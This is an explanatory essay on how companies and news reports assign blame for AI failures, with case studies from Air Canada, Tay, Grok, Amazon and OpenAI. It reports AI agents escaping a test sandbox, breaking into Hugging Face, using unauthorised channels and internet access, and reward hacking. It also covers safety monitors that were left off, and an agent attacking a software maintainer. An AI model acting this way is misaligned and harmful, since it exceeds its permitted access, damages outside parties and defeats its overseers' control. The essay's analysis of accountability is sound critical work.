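# How describing AI failures as automated affects accountability and the incentives of AI labs

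## What it means to call an AI failure automated

An automated framing describes a failure as something an artificial intelligence (AI) system did and leaves out the people whose decisions made it possible. Examples include "the model went rogue" and "the algorithm turned her down". Companies, journalists and officials all use such framings. Scholars of computing ethics have warned since the 1990s that this makes it harder to hold anyone accountable for the damage. Others reply that some machine behaviour was nobody's choice, and that an accurate report has to say so.

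A small Canadian case shows how much turns on the wording. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot's reply was that a passenger who had already travelled could still apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The airline's policy ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt took the dispute to a small-claims body in British Columbia, and the facts come from the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). A reporter could put the central event in at least three ways:

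- "The chatbot gave wrong advice." This is true, but the airline has dropped out, and software stands where a company or a person might have stood.
- "Wrong advice was given." Now the software has gone as well, and only the harm remains.
- "The airline's chatbot, released without checks, gave wrong advice." A reader learns whose chatbot it was and what decision came before the error. The managers who took that decision are still missing, and so is whoever built the software.

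Both short versions are agentless wording, meaning they report a harm without naming a person or organisation that caused it. "The chatbot gave wrong advice" is also an automated framing, because it puts the chatbot in the place of the missing person. The long version, however, has to be proved. The tribunal found that Air Canada "did not take reasonable care to ensure its chatbot was accurate", but it made no finding about what checks the airline ran before release. A careful writer who has only a screenshot might have good reason to use a short version.

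Sentences can also leave people out in less obvious ways. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), an experimental study, compared more and less human-sounding versions of the same texts. The versions differed in how human the verb sounds ("crafting" or "producing"), in whether the AI appears as an agent ("AI is producing content") or a tool ("AI is being used to produce content"), and often in both. The tool version implies that somebody is using the AI but doesn't name anyone, so switching to it removes the automated framing and still leaves the person out. Abstract nouns can also hide who is responsible. In research on generative AI in higher education, *Who Acts, Who Knows, Who Answers?* (2026) counted 800 passive constructions, 780 of them with no agent, and 1,152 responsibility-related nouns such as "governance" and "verification". A sentence like "governance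 is needed" doesn't specify who convenes the meetings, who pays or who enforces the result. The counts come from rough search rules and one academic literature, so they suggest a habit but don't show how common it is in news stories or company statements.

### Responsibility, accountability and liability

Everyday speech runs these three words together, and arguments about AI failures often go wrong at that point.

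A person is responsible for an outcome when it is appropriate to praise or blame them for it, or to expect them to repair it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), most philosophical accounts share at least three conditions for responsibility. The person must have a causal connection to the outcome, usually with some control over it, must be able to know and consider the likely consequences, and must be free to act otherwise. A manager who could have compared a chatbot's answers with the published fare policy, and had reason to expect mistakes, would meet all three conditions, but a call-centre employee who never saw the exchange would not.

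*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a court, a parliament or a journalist. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens wrote this definition for the study of European Union institutions, and writers on AI have since adopted it. He requires that consequences be possible, though not that they be imposed, because without that possibility the actor is only providing information. By this definition, a company that publishes a candid post about its own failure has informed the public but has not yet accounted to anyone if nobody has standing to question it.

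Liability is a legal duty to pay for or otherwise answer for harm. The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay Moffatt 812.02 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) distinguish liable parties, who compensate victims, from accountable ones, who step forward to answer for what they did. The same party is often both, but under strict liability a court can order a company to pay without proof of fault. Blame can also fall on the wrong person. For example, people may blame a safety driver for the actions of a car that the driver barely controlled. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this position.

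Four roles recur in these disputes. The developer is the organisation that builds or trains the system. The deployer puts it to use and decides what it can access and do. The operator is the person nearest the system when it fails, such as a pilot, a safety driver or a reviewer. The user is the person who asks it for something or relies on its output. Air Canada was the deployer of its chatbot and Moffatt was the user. The ruling mentions no operator, and it does not identify a developer because the airline gave the tribunal no information about the nature of the chatbot. A laboratory that tests its own model can be developer, deployer and operator at once.

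### How a model can produce what nobody wrote

A programmer who writes a refund calculator types in the rule, and a wrong refund leads back to a line of code with an author. A trained model has no such line. Its developers gather a large body of examples, choose a numerical goal and run a procedure that adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs score well against that goal. The finished model then responds to requests that its developers never saw. Nobody typed the response and, in most uses, nobody approves it before the user reads it. (The tribunal's ruling leaves open whether Air Canada's chatbot worked this way or drew on scripted answers. If it was scripted, some person wrote the wrong sentence.)

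Training can produce results that nobody involved expected. Singhal (2026), in *The Conscience Fallacy*, cites an experiment in which researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4o further on a narrow set of insecure code. The resulting model gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects and said that AI should enslave humans, although none of the code examples contained that opinion. Much smaller choices also matter. Cooper and colleagues cite work on tumour detection in which changing only the order of the training examples led to surprisingly variable performance.

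People nonetheless make decisions throughout the process. Cooper and colleagues describe how people define the task, collect the data, pick a type of model, train many versions, select the "best" one by a measure they have adopted, release it and monitor it. For the most advanced models, Singhal adds the people who rank sample outputs, those who write the principles a developer trains its model on, and the staff who set the test thresholds that trigger extra safeguards. The customer then makes further decisions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) lists procurement, configuration and deployment among the choices that the phrase "the AI decided" obscures.

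An output that nobody wrote can still result from people's decisions. Singhal concludes that a model "goes rogue" only relative to a line that people drew, and that the phrase presents a gap in human judgement as an act of the machine. The argument shows that people contributed, but not that any of them was at fault. For example, a worker who ranked a few hundred sample answers helped shape the model but could not have foreseen what it would do two years later. Singhal allows for this by tying each person's share of responsibility to their knowledge, authority and ability to intervene. Some philosophers think that for certain harms no one's share is large enough to support blame, which they call a responsibility gap.

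### From an incident to a change in behaviour

An AI failure can lead to safer practice in five steps: the incident, the public account of it, the attribution of blame, a sanction or rule, and a change in how the laboratory or company behaves. Bovens's stages of informing, questioning and judging correspond roughly to the middle three. Any step can break down, and an early breakdown weakens the later ones.

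| Link | In the Air Canada case | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Incident | The chatbot misstated the refund rule | Nobody notices, or nobody keeps evidence |
| Public account | Moffatt's screenshot, the airline's emails, the published ruling | The account omits the people who made the relevant choices |
| Attribution of blame | The tribunal found the airline negligent | Blame settles on the software, or on someone with little control |
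| Sanction or rule | An order to pay 812.02 dollars | No body has the power to impose anything |
| Change in behaviour | The airline planned to update the chatbot | The company corrects one output and leaves its way of working alone |

The case also shows that the links need not come in order. In February 2023, a year before the ruling, an Air Canada representative admitted the "misleading words" and told Moffatt that the airline had noted the issue so that it could update the chatbot. One customer's complaint was enough to prompt the promise of a repair, though the airline still refused the refund. A company may act without a sanction when the damage is embarrassing and the fix is cheap. Singhal worries that when people blame a failure on the model, the developer adds a safeguard or tightens a threshold, and the decisions that produced the failure go unrecorded.

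### Nissenbaum's four barriers

The classic statement of the problem is the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's 1996 essay *Accountability in a Computerized Society*. It starts from Joel Feinberg's analysis of blame, in which a person is to blame for a harm when their faulty action caused it. Nissenbaum feared that computers would increase the number of harms for which no one takes responsibility, either because people are honestly unsure who is to blame or because they are evading blame. She named four barriers to accountability: many hands, bugs, the computer as scapegoat, and ownership without liability. She also co-wrote the 2022 paper by Cooper and colleagues, which examines how machine learning affects each barrier.

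The problem of many hands arises when so many people contribute to a system that no one can easily tell who should answer for it. Nissenbaum found it in companies where no single person makes all the decisions, teams that each write one module, programs that depend on other programs, and hardware that may be at fault. The standard example is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to three deaths. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists software errors, inadequate testing, a bad interface, exaggerated claims of reliability and poor follow-up of accident reports as contributing factors. One operator had seen so many cryptic error messages that she tended to ignore them. The investigators, Leveson and Turner, concluded that it was hard to place the blame on a single person. This doesn't mean that everyone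 was blameless, since many of those people could have acted differently.

Machine learning increases the number of people who contribute to a system. A large company's general-purpose model is already the work of many people, and a small firm may then adapt it for a use its makers never specified. Cooper and colleagues still regard tracing harms from these systems as a technical challenge that engineers can meet. Singhal also notes that training combines all these contributions into one set of weights, so a flaw from any of them reaches every copy of the model at once.

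If programmers treat bugs as natural hazards, nobody is at fault when one does damage, and the bug becomes, in Nissenbaum's words, the "consequence of a glorious technology for which we hold no one accountable". Better debugging tools meant that some errors once considered inevitable came to count as negligence, but machine learning has made it easier to call errors unavoidable, because a statistical model will always get some cases wrong. Cooper and colleagues imagine a skin-cancer detector with a tested accuracy of 94 per cent. Its developers can describe any missed tumour as one of the expected errors. That description is statistically sound, but people decided that 94 per cent was good enough to release the detector.

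Blaming the computer is the barrier to accountability closest to describing AI failures as automated. Nissenbaum observed that once people have one explanation for an injury, they tend to underestimate the part that humans played. She compared the computer to a bullet, which plays a causal role in a shooting but has no intentions. Cooper and colleagues add subtler scapegoats, such as chance and mathematics. When critics found racial bias in a risk-assessment tool used in American courts, its maker, Northpointe, pointed to the mathematical conflict between measures of fairness and to one measure that showed no bias. A developer can also switch between excuses. If a patient who had a missed tumour will not accept that "the model performed within its error rate", the developer can call the miss a bug, and if the bug looks like negligence, the developer can go back to citing the error rate.

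The software industry claims strong property rights in its software but disclaims responsibility for what the software does, often in the terms of service. This pattern is called ownership without liability. Companies that sell AI systems have extended it by citing trade secrets to keep out independent auditors and by blaming users for misusing products whose instructions were unclear. Cooper and colleagues favour strict liability for a range of harms to which many people contribute, because it shifts the cost of harms seen as "bad luck" from victims to the firms best placed to prevent them.

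Researchers disagree about whether these obstacles to accountability can be removed. Cooper and colleagues are fairly hopeful, citing algorithmic fairness, where researchers could have dismissed discriminatory outputs as bugs or a fact of statistics but came to expect one another to correct them. Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026), in *No One to Blame*, argue that better standards will not remove some obstacles. No court can imprison an AI system, and some organisations profit from arrangements that absorb blame, known in the literature as accountability sinks. From 15 papers and 27 expert interviews, they compiled 20 warning signs and found 17 of them in OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. One OpenClaw agent attacked the maintainer of a software project who had rejected its contribution. The agent had a made-up human identity, and nobody could identify its operator.

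In that case, an honest reporter could write little more than "the agent did it." The interviews and papers record what experts describe, but they don't measure how often accountability fails. Nguyen and colleagues limit their claim that no effort can succeed to the current arrangement of people, systems and institutions, so the disagreement is narrower than it first looks. A rule that tied every such agent to a registered operator would change that arrangement and give the maintainer someone to question.

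## How companies explain harmful outputs

Nobody could identify the operator of that OpenClaw agent, but in most AI failures the company behind the system is known. That company usually gives the first full explanation, because it has the logs, the system's instructions and the training records. In the best-known cases, companies have blamed outsiders who provoked the system, a single employee or software update, customers who misused the product, or the system itself. Any of these explanations can be true, but each focuses on an event close to the harm and tends to leave out earlier decisions about design, testing and permissions.

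Only the claim that the system acted by itself strictly describes the failure as automated. The other explanations involve a person, but usually one who works outside the company or has little power inside it.

### Outsiders provoked it

In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that imitated a young American woman. Within a day it was posting racist messages and denying the Holocaust, and Microsoft took it offline. A spokesperson blamed "a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills", according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. The next day Peter Lee, a corporate vice president at Microsoft Research, apologised for the tweets, which he said did not reflect what the company stood for, "nor how we designed Tay".

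Users did abuse Tay, but they could also order it to repeat whatever they typed, as the technology site Neowin pointed out, and some of the most hateful tweets came about that way. Unless that function got into the product by accident, somebody at Microsoft designed or approved it. Somebody also decided that the bot was ready for all of Twitter. The spokesperson mentioned the users who exploited the function but not the people who supplied it.

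The attack is a weaker excuse for Microsoft if its staff could have foreseen it. A public bot that repeats strangers' words on command is an obvious target for pranks, so the excuse is weak for the tweets in which Tay repeated users' words. It is stronger for the offensive replies that Tay composed itself, which were harder to predict.

### One employee or one bad update

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, answers questions on the social network X. For several hours on 14 May 2025, it responded to questions about baseball and streaming services with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim that a South African court has called imagined. Late the next day, xAI said that "an unauthorized modification was made to the Grok response bot's prompt". This refers to the system prompt, the written instructions that the chatbot receives with every question. Casey Newton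 noted in Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* that the company did not say who had made the change.

xAI's sentence is a clear case of agentless wording. News reports supplied the missing person: the Associated Press story that Newsday (2025) carried attributed the change to an employee, and CNN's Hadas Gold later wrote of a "rogue employee" in Gold's *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts*. Even with an employee in the story, a reader learns nothing about the managers who decided who could edit the instructions of a live product, or how xAI would notice if somebody did so at a quarter past three in the morning.

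xAI said that someone had "circumvented" its review process. It had reason to know by then that the process was weak. In February 2025 users had discovered an instruction telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, blamed an employee who "hasn't fully absorbed xAI's culture yet" and who, he said, had not asked anyone for confirmation. One person's misjudgement might explain the February incident. By May, when a second unapproved change had reached the public, the better explanation was the review process itself, and that was the management's job.

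The company's promised repairs also suggested that the problem went beyond one bad employee. It said it would publish Grok's system prompts, stop employees from changing them without review and hire a team to monitor the chatbot around the clock. In several of the cases that follow, the repairs are also a better guide to the missing decisions than the explanation is. A repair shows what the company had the power to change. It doesn't prove that the company was negligent, since people also learn from accidents that nobody could have predicted.

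Grok failed again in July 2025, when it praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". On 9 July, Musk first explained that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", which put the blame on users. A few days later, xAI blamed a software update that had brought back "deprecated code", or old code marked for retirement. The update was live for 16 hours. xAI said it had run experiments to find the lines responsible, and Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduced those lines. One line read "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", and another instructed Grok to reply "just like a human" and keep the post engaging.

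This was an unusually detailed account of the technical cause. But someone wrote these plain-English instructions, and xAI did not say who, why they were still in the system or who approved the update that revived them. The word "deprecated" also suggests that nobody wanted the instructions, which is hard to reconcile with what xAI was doing at the time. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reported that the company had changed Grok's published instructions over the preceding holiday weekend, telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". In June, Musk had asked X users for "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" statements to use in training, and many of the replies were false.

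The order of events shows that the company's leaders wanted a chatbot with roughly the tone that the old lines specified. It doesn't prove that the new published instruction caused the posts, and xAI's experiments pointed to other lines. Musk's claim that users manipulated the chatbot has weaker support. Engadget reported that some of the Nazi references were unprompted, and the historian Angus Johnston called the company's explanations "easily falsified" in an article excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

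### The customer misused it

Sixteen-year-old Adam Raine died by suicide in April 2025. His family sued OpenAI, alleging that its chatbot ChatGPT had encouraged him. In a court filing that November, OpenAI listed possible causes of his death, including "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT", quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine's ChatGPT Rule Violations*. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Raine had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act", according to Carrier Management (2025).

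A court filing differs somewhat from a public explanation. Defence lawyers list every argument they might need, which seems to explain the string of near-synonyms. Still, the argument depends on a boundary between proper and improper use that OpenAI itself set in its terms and conditions. Focusing on the user's conduct also draws attention away from OpenAI's own choices about how the chatbot should respond to someone in distress, when a conversation should be passed to a person, and what a teenager could do without a parent's knowledge. After the family sued, OpenAI announced controls that let parents limit a teenager's use and receive alerts about possible distress.

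In January 2026, after about a week of complaints that Grok was producing sexualised images of real people without their consent, including images of minors, X's safety team warned anyone "using or prompting Grok to make illegal content". Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026) noted that the response included no apology for how Grok worked. On 14 January, Musk wrote that Grok "does not spontaneously generate images", in a post quoted by ForkLog (2026). This is true, since somebody typed each request, and those who asked for illegal images deserve blame.

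In this case there is also a rough measure of how much the outputs depended on the company. The research group AI Forensics, in *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026), examined 20,000 images that Grok made on X between 25 December and 1 January and found that around half showed people in minimal clothing. By 13 and 14 January the share had dropped below 10 per cent, which the group took as a sign that X had added safeguards. DW reported that X announced at about that time that it had put in place "technological measures" against editing pictures of real people into revealing clothes. Fear of suspension may also have deterred some users, and minimal clothing is a much wider category than illegal content. But users' habits seem unlikely to have changed that much in two weeks without changes to the software. Saying that "the user misused it" leaves out the company's decision to release the image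 tool before those limits existed.

Amazon has used a similar explanation for the opposite purpose, to clear an AI system of blame. In February 2026 the Financial Times linked a December 2025 outage at Amazon's cloud business to Kiro, an AI coding agent that Amazon uses and sells. Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It told The Stack that an engineer had broader permissions than expected, and called this "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue".

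Amazon attributed the outage to a person rather than to its AI tool, but this explanation was no more informative about management. Amazon's leaders had set a goal that 80 per cent of developers use the tool every week and were tracking adoption closely, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. The engineer was working under that target, with permissions that somebody else had granted. Amazon afterwards made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. An account that names a person is incomplete unless it also covers the people who set the conditions that person worked under.

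### OpenAI's two accounts of the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing whose models were behind it. OpenAI acknowledged on 21 July that the models were its own.

OpenAI (2026) headed that first post "OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation". The title covers the clean-up and leaves out whose models did the damage. In the text, OpenAI wrote that the models were "hyperfocused" on solving the test and went to "extreme lengths to achieve a rather narrow testing goal". This is the plainest recent example of a company explaining that a system acted by itself. A short account can be written differently: the programmer Simon Willison,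 in Willison (2026), summed up the same post by saying that OpenAI "confesses that it was their agent harness that did this". (A harness is the software around a model that passes it tasks and carries out its actions.)

OpenAI quickly came under pressure to give a fuller account. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that AI executives were demanding details and that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had dodged journalists' questions. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, called for "radical transparency", according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack* (2026). On 26 August OpenAI published a technical report and a long summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The pressure may not have prompted these publications, because OpenAI had described its first post as preliminary and promised more.

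| | OpenAI on 21 July | OpenAI on 26 August |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | "Intentionally not enabled", because the test was meant to measure hacking ability | Reduced; protections that customers' versions have were missing |
| Monitoring | A general need to strengthen monitoring of internal tests | Monitors existed but "did not run on the evaluations in this incident" |
| Earlier warnings | None mentioned | An internal team saw warning signs in late May |
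| Discovery | OpenAI's security team found the activity "internally" | An alert on 19 July, linked to Hugging Face on 20 July |
| The models' behaviour | "Hyperfocused" | "Dangerous actions that no human directed", with causes in training and task design |
| Overall judgement | Safety "must keep pace with rapidly advancing capabilities" | The incident "should never have occurred" |

OpenAI disclosed the reduced safeguards in its first post, in July, and Axios reported them the same day in *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The August post differed partly in its grammar. In July, OpenAI used the passive voice to say that the deployment safeguards "were intentionally not enabled", though elsewhere in the post it wrote that "we" run such tests without the usual filters. In August, it named itself as the actor, writing that "we did not extend the powerful safeguards"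 used for public models to all internal tests. Neither post identifies the person or committee who approved the arrangement.

The admission about monitoring was new and is more damaging. A lab that wants to know the most a model can do has a reason to switch off refusals, because a model that refuses to hack will look less capable than it is. That reason doesn't apply to monitoring, because OpenAI's monitors read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts, and can alert staff without restricting what the model tries in the test. The company was already using them on many training runs and on most of its internal coding agents. In August it estimated that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably generous, because OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to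 improve the monitors, and the ones it had in early July might have caught less.

In late May, an internal team noticed that an agent was using an unauthorised message channel and that models had gained internet access they were not supposed to have. On 5 July, OpenAI opened a security incident over related activity, made some repairs and resumed the tests. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled that incident did not know about the message channel or understand how much the agents were communicating. People at OpenAI collectively had enough information to be worried, but those who had it were not the ones making the decision, which is an example of Nissenbaum's problem of many hands within one company. The team that saw the signs met the knowledge condition for responsibility better than the leaders did. Whether the leaders ought to have known depends on the rules for passing such reports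 upward, which OpenAI says it is now making clearer.

OpenAI's wording was inconsistent even within one day. In the summary, it wrote that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". In the technical report, as quoted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), it wrote that the same signals "could have" done so. By writing "should have", OpenAI admitted that somebody failed to do what was expected of them, whereas "could have" describes a missed opportunity.

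OpenAI's July statement about how the activity was discovered was accurate, but it flattered the company by leaving out how late the discovery was. OpenAI's security team found the activity internally, and the post credited Hugging Face with detecting and stopping it on Hugging Face's own systems. Forlini reported that on 17 July, a day after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI found out that its own models were responsible.

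The word "hyperfocused" also draws attention to the model's temperament, whereas OpenAI's explanation in August described conditions that its staff had set. None of the company's models had ever correctly answered 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the models discussed among themselves during the incident. Some models had far larger reasoning budgets than any customer can buy, and they rarely stopped when a task looked impossible. OpenAI also found that attempts at complicated cheating had become more common during one of the training runs behind the main model, and that training had then rewarded them. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend. Nobody at OpenAI chose the break-in, but staff did choose the tasks, the budgets and the scoring, and describing the model as "hyperfocused"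 left those choices out.

#### The hundredfold difference

After the incident, OpenAI built a test to measure how often a model would compromise infrastructure while working on the same kind of tasks. It compared the set-up used in July with the public ChatGPT set-up, including ChatGPT's harness and system prompt. The tendency to compromise infrastructure "can drop over 100x" under the public set-up.

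The hundredfold fall is the most useful number in either account because it shows how much the behaviour depended on the model's surroundings. If the behaviour had come from the model alone, changing the surroundings would have made little difference. The people who chose the set-up therefore had a great deal of influence over the risk, however much they understood about it at the time.

However, "can drop" may describe the best result rather than the average one. OpenAI designed the test itself, after the fact, and its summary gives no starting rate. The starting rate matters because the reduction is relative. If, hypothetically, half of all runs went wrong under the July set-up, a hundredfold reduction would leave one failure in 200 runs, and a laboratory that starts thousands of runs would still see several failures. The tendency was in the trained model, and the public set-up made the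 failures much rarer but did not remove the tendency.

### Blame, advertising and control

Most of the public argument about OpenAI's account took place in July, before the company admitted the gaps in monitoring or the May warning. Readers can therefore use the August post to check some of what each side said.

Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, objected to portraying the AI as an independent agent, which he thought needlessly humanised the software and eased the pressure on OpenAI. He said in NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* that turning off particular safeguards "is a human decision". The August admissions support him, and the hundredfold figure suggests that the decision mattered more than anyone outside OpenAI could have known in July.

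There is less support for Cools's other claim, that the system "followed specific instructions based on the prompt". On the available evidence, the models went beyond their instructions. OpenAI did instruct them to hack, and says the test prompts them to attempt "advanced exploitation using complex attack paths". But nothing it has published suggests that anyone told them to attack a real company. One of the chains of thought that OpenAI released describes the attack on Hugging Face as "arguably unauthorized", and in others the models declined to take part. Outsiders can't settle the question, because OpenAI selected those excerpts and, as Forlini noted, has not published the exact prompt.

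In the same NPR report, Colin Shea-Blymyer, a cybersecurity researcher at Georgetown University, emphasized the model's autonomy. He called the attack "almost entirely self-directed" and said it showed more autonomy than anyone had seen before in a language model's hacking. He also compared the test to telling a student to do bad things, locking the room and leaving for the weekend. His comparison includes a person who gives the instruction and leaves, so his view of the model's autonomy is compatible with Cools's view of the company's responsibility.

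The sharpest criticism of the July post came from Kate Klonick, a law professor at St. John's University. *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (Klonick, 2026) argued that OpenAI had described a control failure "in the register of awe", presenting the break-in as evidence of how capable its models were rather than as negligence. "The apology doubles as an advertisement," she wrote. She pointed out that OpenAI had enrolled its victim in a programme that gives security teams access to its models, and that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. She claimed that OpenAI used the crisis to its advantage, not that it staged the attack, and she worries that lawmakers who accept its description will choose the wrong remedies.

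Klonick borrowed the term "criti-hype" from *You're Doing It Wrong: Notes on Criticism and Technology Hype*, an essay by Lee Vinsel, a professor of science, technology and society at Virginia Tech. Criti-hype is criticism that accepts an industry's grandest claims about its products but condemns the products instead of praising them. For example, someone who warns that a company's software can control minds is also telling advertisers that the software works. Klonick stretches the term slightly, because Vinsel was writing about critics and OpenAI was describing its own failure, but the idea still mostly applies. If a company reports that its model was too powerful to contain, it tells readers that the model is powerful, whether or not they also conclude that the company was careless.

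Others reached similar conclusions in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*. Johannes Klingebiel, a media researcher, paraphrased OpenAI's message as "it went rogue, so it's not us to blame, it's the model". Marcus Hutchins, a security expert, thought the post was a public relations announcement first and an admission of fault second. He said the real story was that the company had reduced its guardrails and wasn't watching its models closely enough to stop them. His claim about monitoring was largely an inference in July, but OpenAI confirmed it a month later.

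The July post gives some support to the advertising charge. OpenAI wrote that it wanted to help people "calibrate on what models are now capable of", included a chart of models' performance in simulated attacks and invited security teams to apply for access. But a company sincerely trying to warn others would write some of the same things, because defenders need to know what can attack them. A better test than statements about capability is whether the company also volunteers facts that make it look bad. By that test the July post was mixed, since it disclosed the reduced safeguards but not the late discovery, and the August post was considerably better.

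The hundredfold figure is poor advertising in one respect, because it makes the models look less like an unstoppable force and more like software running without its usual precautions. But it also reassures potential ChatGPT customers that the version on sale is much safer than the one that attacked Hugging Face.

Casey Newton answered the critics in Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, where he disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI. He called the idea of a marketing stunt ridiculous because OpenAI had lost control of its models, failed to notice for days and ended up with law enforcement involved. He gave more credence to the suggestion that the company might benefit from presenting a security failure as proof of capability, but doubted that any benefit could outweigh the damage. By 7 August the incident had become a public relations crisis that was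 costing OpenAI millions, according to Forlini's *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (2026). This crisis is strong evidence against a planned stunt but only weak evidence against Klonick's argument, because publicity can go badly for a company that hoped to benefit from it.

Newton mainly argued that models "are not fully under the control of their makers". He conceded that attributing values and intentions to models "risks absolving" the people who build them, but he thought laboratories could still be responsible for their models. When Grok started talking about South Africa in 2025, Newton concluded that chatbots ultimately express what their creators tell them to. That was a fair conclusion about Grok, because someone had typed the instruction. It does not apply to the OpenAI case, where nobody had typed one and the behaviour came out of training.

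"Not fully under control" can mean two things, and the August post contains evidence for both. The first is that OpenAI had controls and did not use them. The missing monitors, the reduced safeguards and the hundredfold difference all fit this reading and support Cools and Klonick's view. The second is that OpenAI did not know how to train a model that would reliably stay within its task. The increase in cheating during training fits this reading, as does OpenAI's comment, quoted by Forlini, that most reward hacks get patched but "some hacks can still slip through". Newton is right about this second problem. Better management in July would not have solved it, but might well have stopped the behaviour from reaching Hugging Face.

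OpenAI's phrase "dangerous actions that no human directed" is therefore accurate, since nobody directed the attack. But it leaves out that people can make an outcome much more likely without directing it, and the rest of the August post mostly describes how they did. Klonick's summary, "someone left the door open", fits the absent monitors and the May warning that never reached the right people. It goes further than the evidence when applied to the test environment itself, because OpenAI says it had tested the environment's isolation beforehand and that the models found flaws nobody knew about.

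Outsiders have not been able to check much of what OpenAI's staff did. OpenAI commissioned two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine what happened, and gave them about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work. According to Forlini, they concluded that the agents already had a way to produce answers to the test and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, which contradicts a common account of the incident. But OpenAI asked the groups to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. The late-May warning, the security incident of 5 July and the alert on 19 July all fall outside those dates, so the public has only OpenAI's account of what its staff knew and decided at those points.

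## How news reports assign responsibility for AI incidents

When an AI failure becomes news, reporters, like everyone else outside the company, often have the company's explanation and few ways to check it. Only a few researchers have measured whom the resulting stories blame. Their results suggest that coverage often describes a danger without holding anyone responsible, and that when a company names a culprit, many reporters blame the same one.

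### The press and Microsoft's Tay

Microsoft blamed users for Tay's racist tweets. *Tay is you. The attribution of responsibility in the algorithmic culture* (Suárez-Gonzalo, Mas-Manchón and Guerrero-Solé, 2019) examined how far the press shared Microsoft's view, using 56 stories from 13 news sites in Spanish and English. Three coders recorded whom each story presented as the cause and whom as the victim.

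Reporters held Twitter users responsible in 40 per cent of the stories (roughly 22) and Microsoft in 17 per cent (roughly 10). They attributed the failure to Tay's machine-learning code in 14 per cent. In a third of the stories, they treated Tay as a human being or a "baby robot" that its abusers had harmed. They counted the people Tay had insulted, such as women and ethnic minorities, among the victims in only 12 per cent.

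Suárez-Gonzalo and colleagues conclude that the press adopted Microsoft's account of the Tay incident. The stronger evidence for this is that 21 per cent of stories closely repeated remarks from a conference speech by Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. The press and Microsoft also blamed the same people, but that doesn't prove the conclusion, because the abuse took place in public and reporters could have seen it for themselves. The sample begins in April 2016 and Tay went online in late March, so it may leave out the most useful stories, those written before Microsoft had explained itself.

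Reporters blamed the software much less often than they blamed its users, so describing the failure as automated was not the main way they left Microsoft out of the story.

### Stories that hold nobody responsible

Scandals like Tay invite blame, but Brantner and Saurwein (2021) studied more ordinary coverage in *Covering Technology Risks and Responsibility*. They coded 1,176 articles about robots, algorithms, AI or automation in general, drawn from a random sample of Austrian news published between 1991 and 2018. They counted a responsibility claim whenever anyone in an article held somebody responsible for a problem, or called on somebody to solve or prevent one.

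The sample contained 296 responsibility claims, which appeared in 161 articles (13.7 per cent). Almost 40 per cent of the articles mentioned a risk, and 68 per cent of those held nobody responsible for it. Both risks and responsibility claims became more common over time, and by 2018 one article in four contained a responsibility claim. These claims appeared in 35 per cent of articles about algorithms, compared with 7 per cent of those about robots.

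| Group | Share of claims directed at it | Share of claims made by it |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | 44.6% | 32.4% |
| Politicians and government | 23.3% | 5.4% |
| Civil society, or society at large | 14.5% | 8.8% |
| Science and education | 7.4% | 30.7% |
| Individuals | 6.8% | 1.4% |
| Journalists and media | 2.0% | 21.3% |
| Courts | 1.4% | none |

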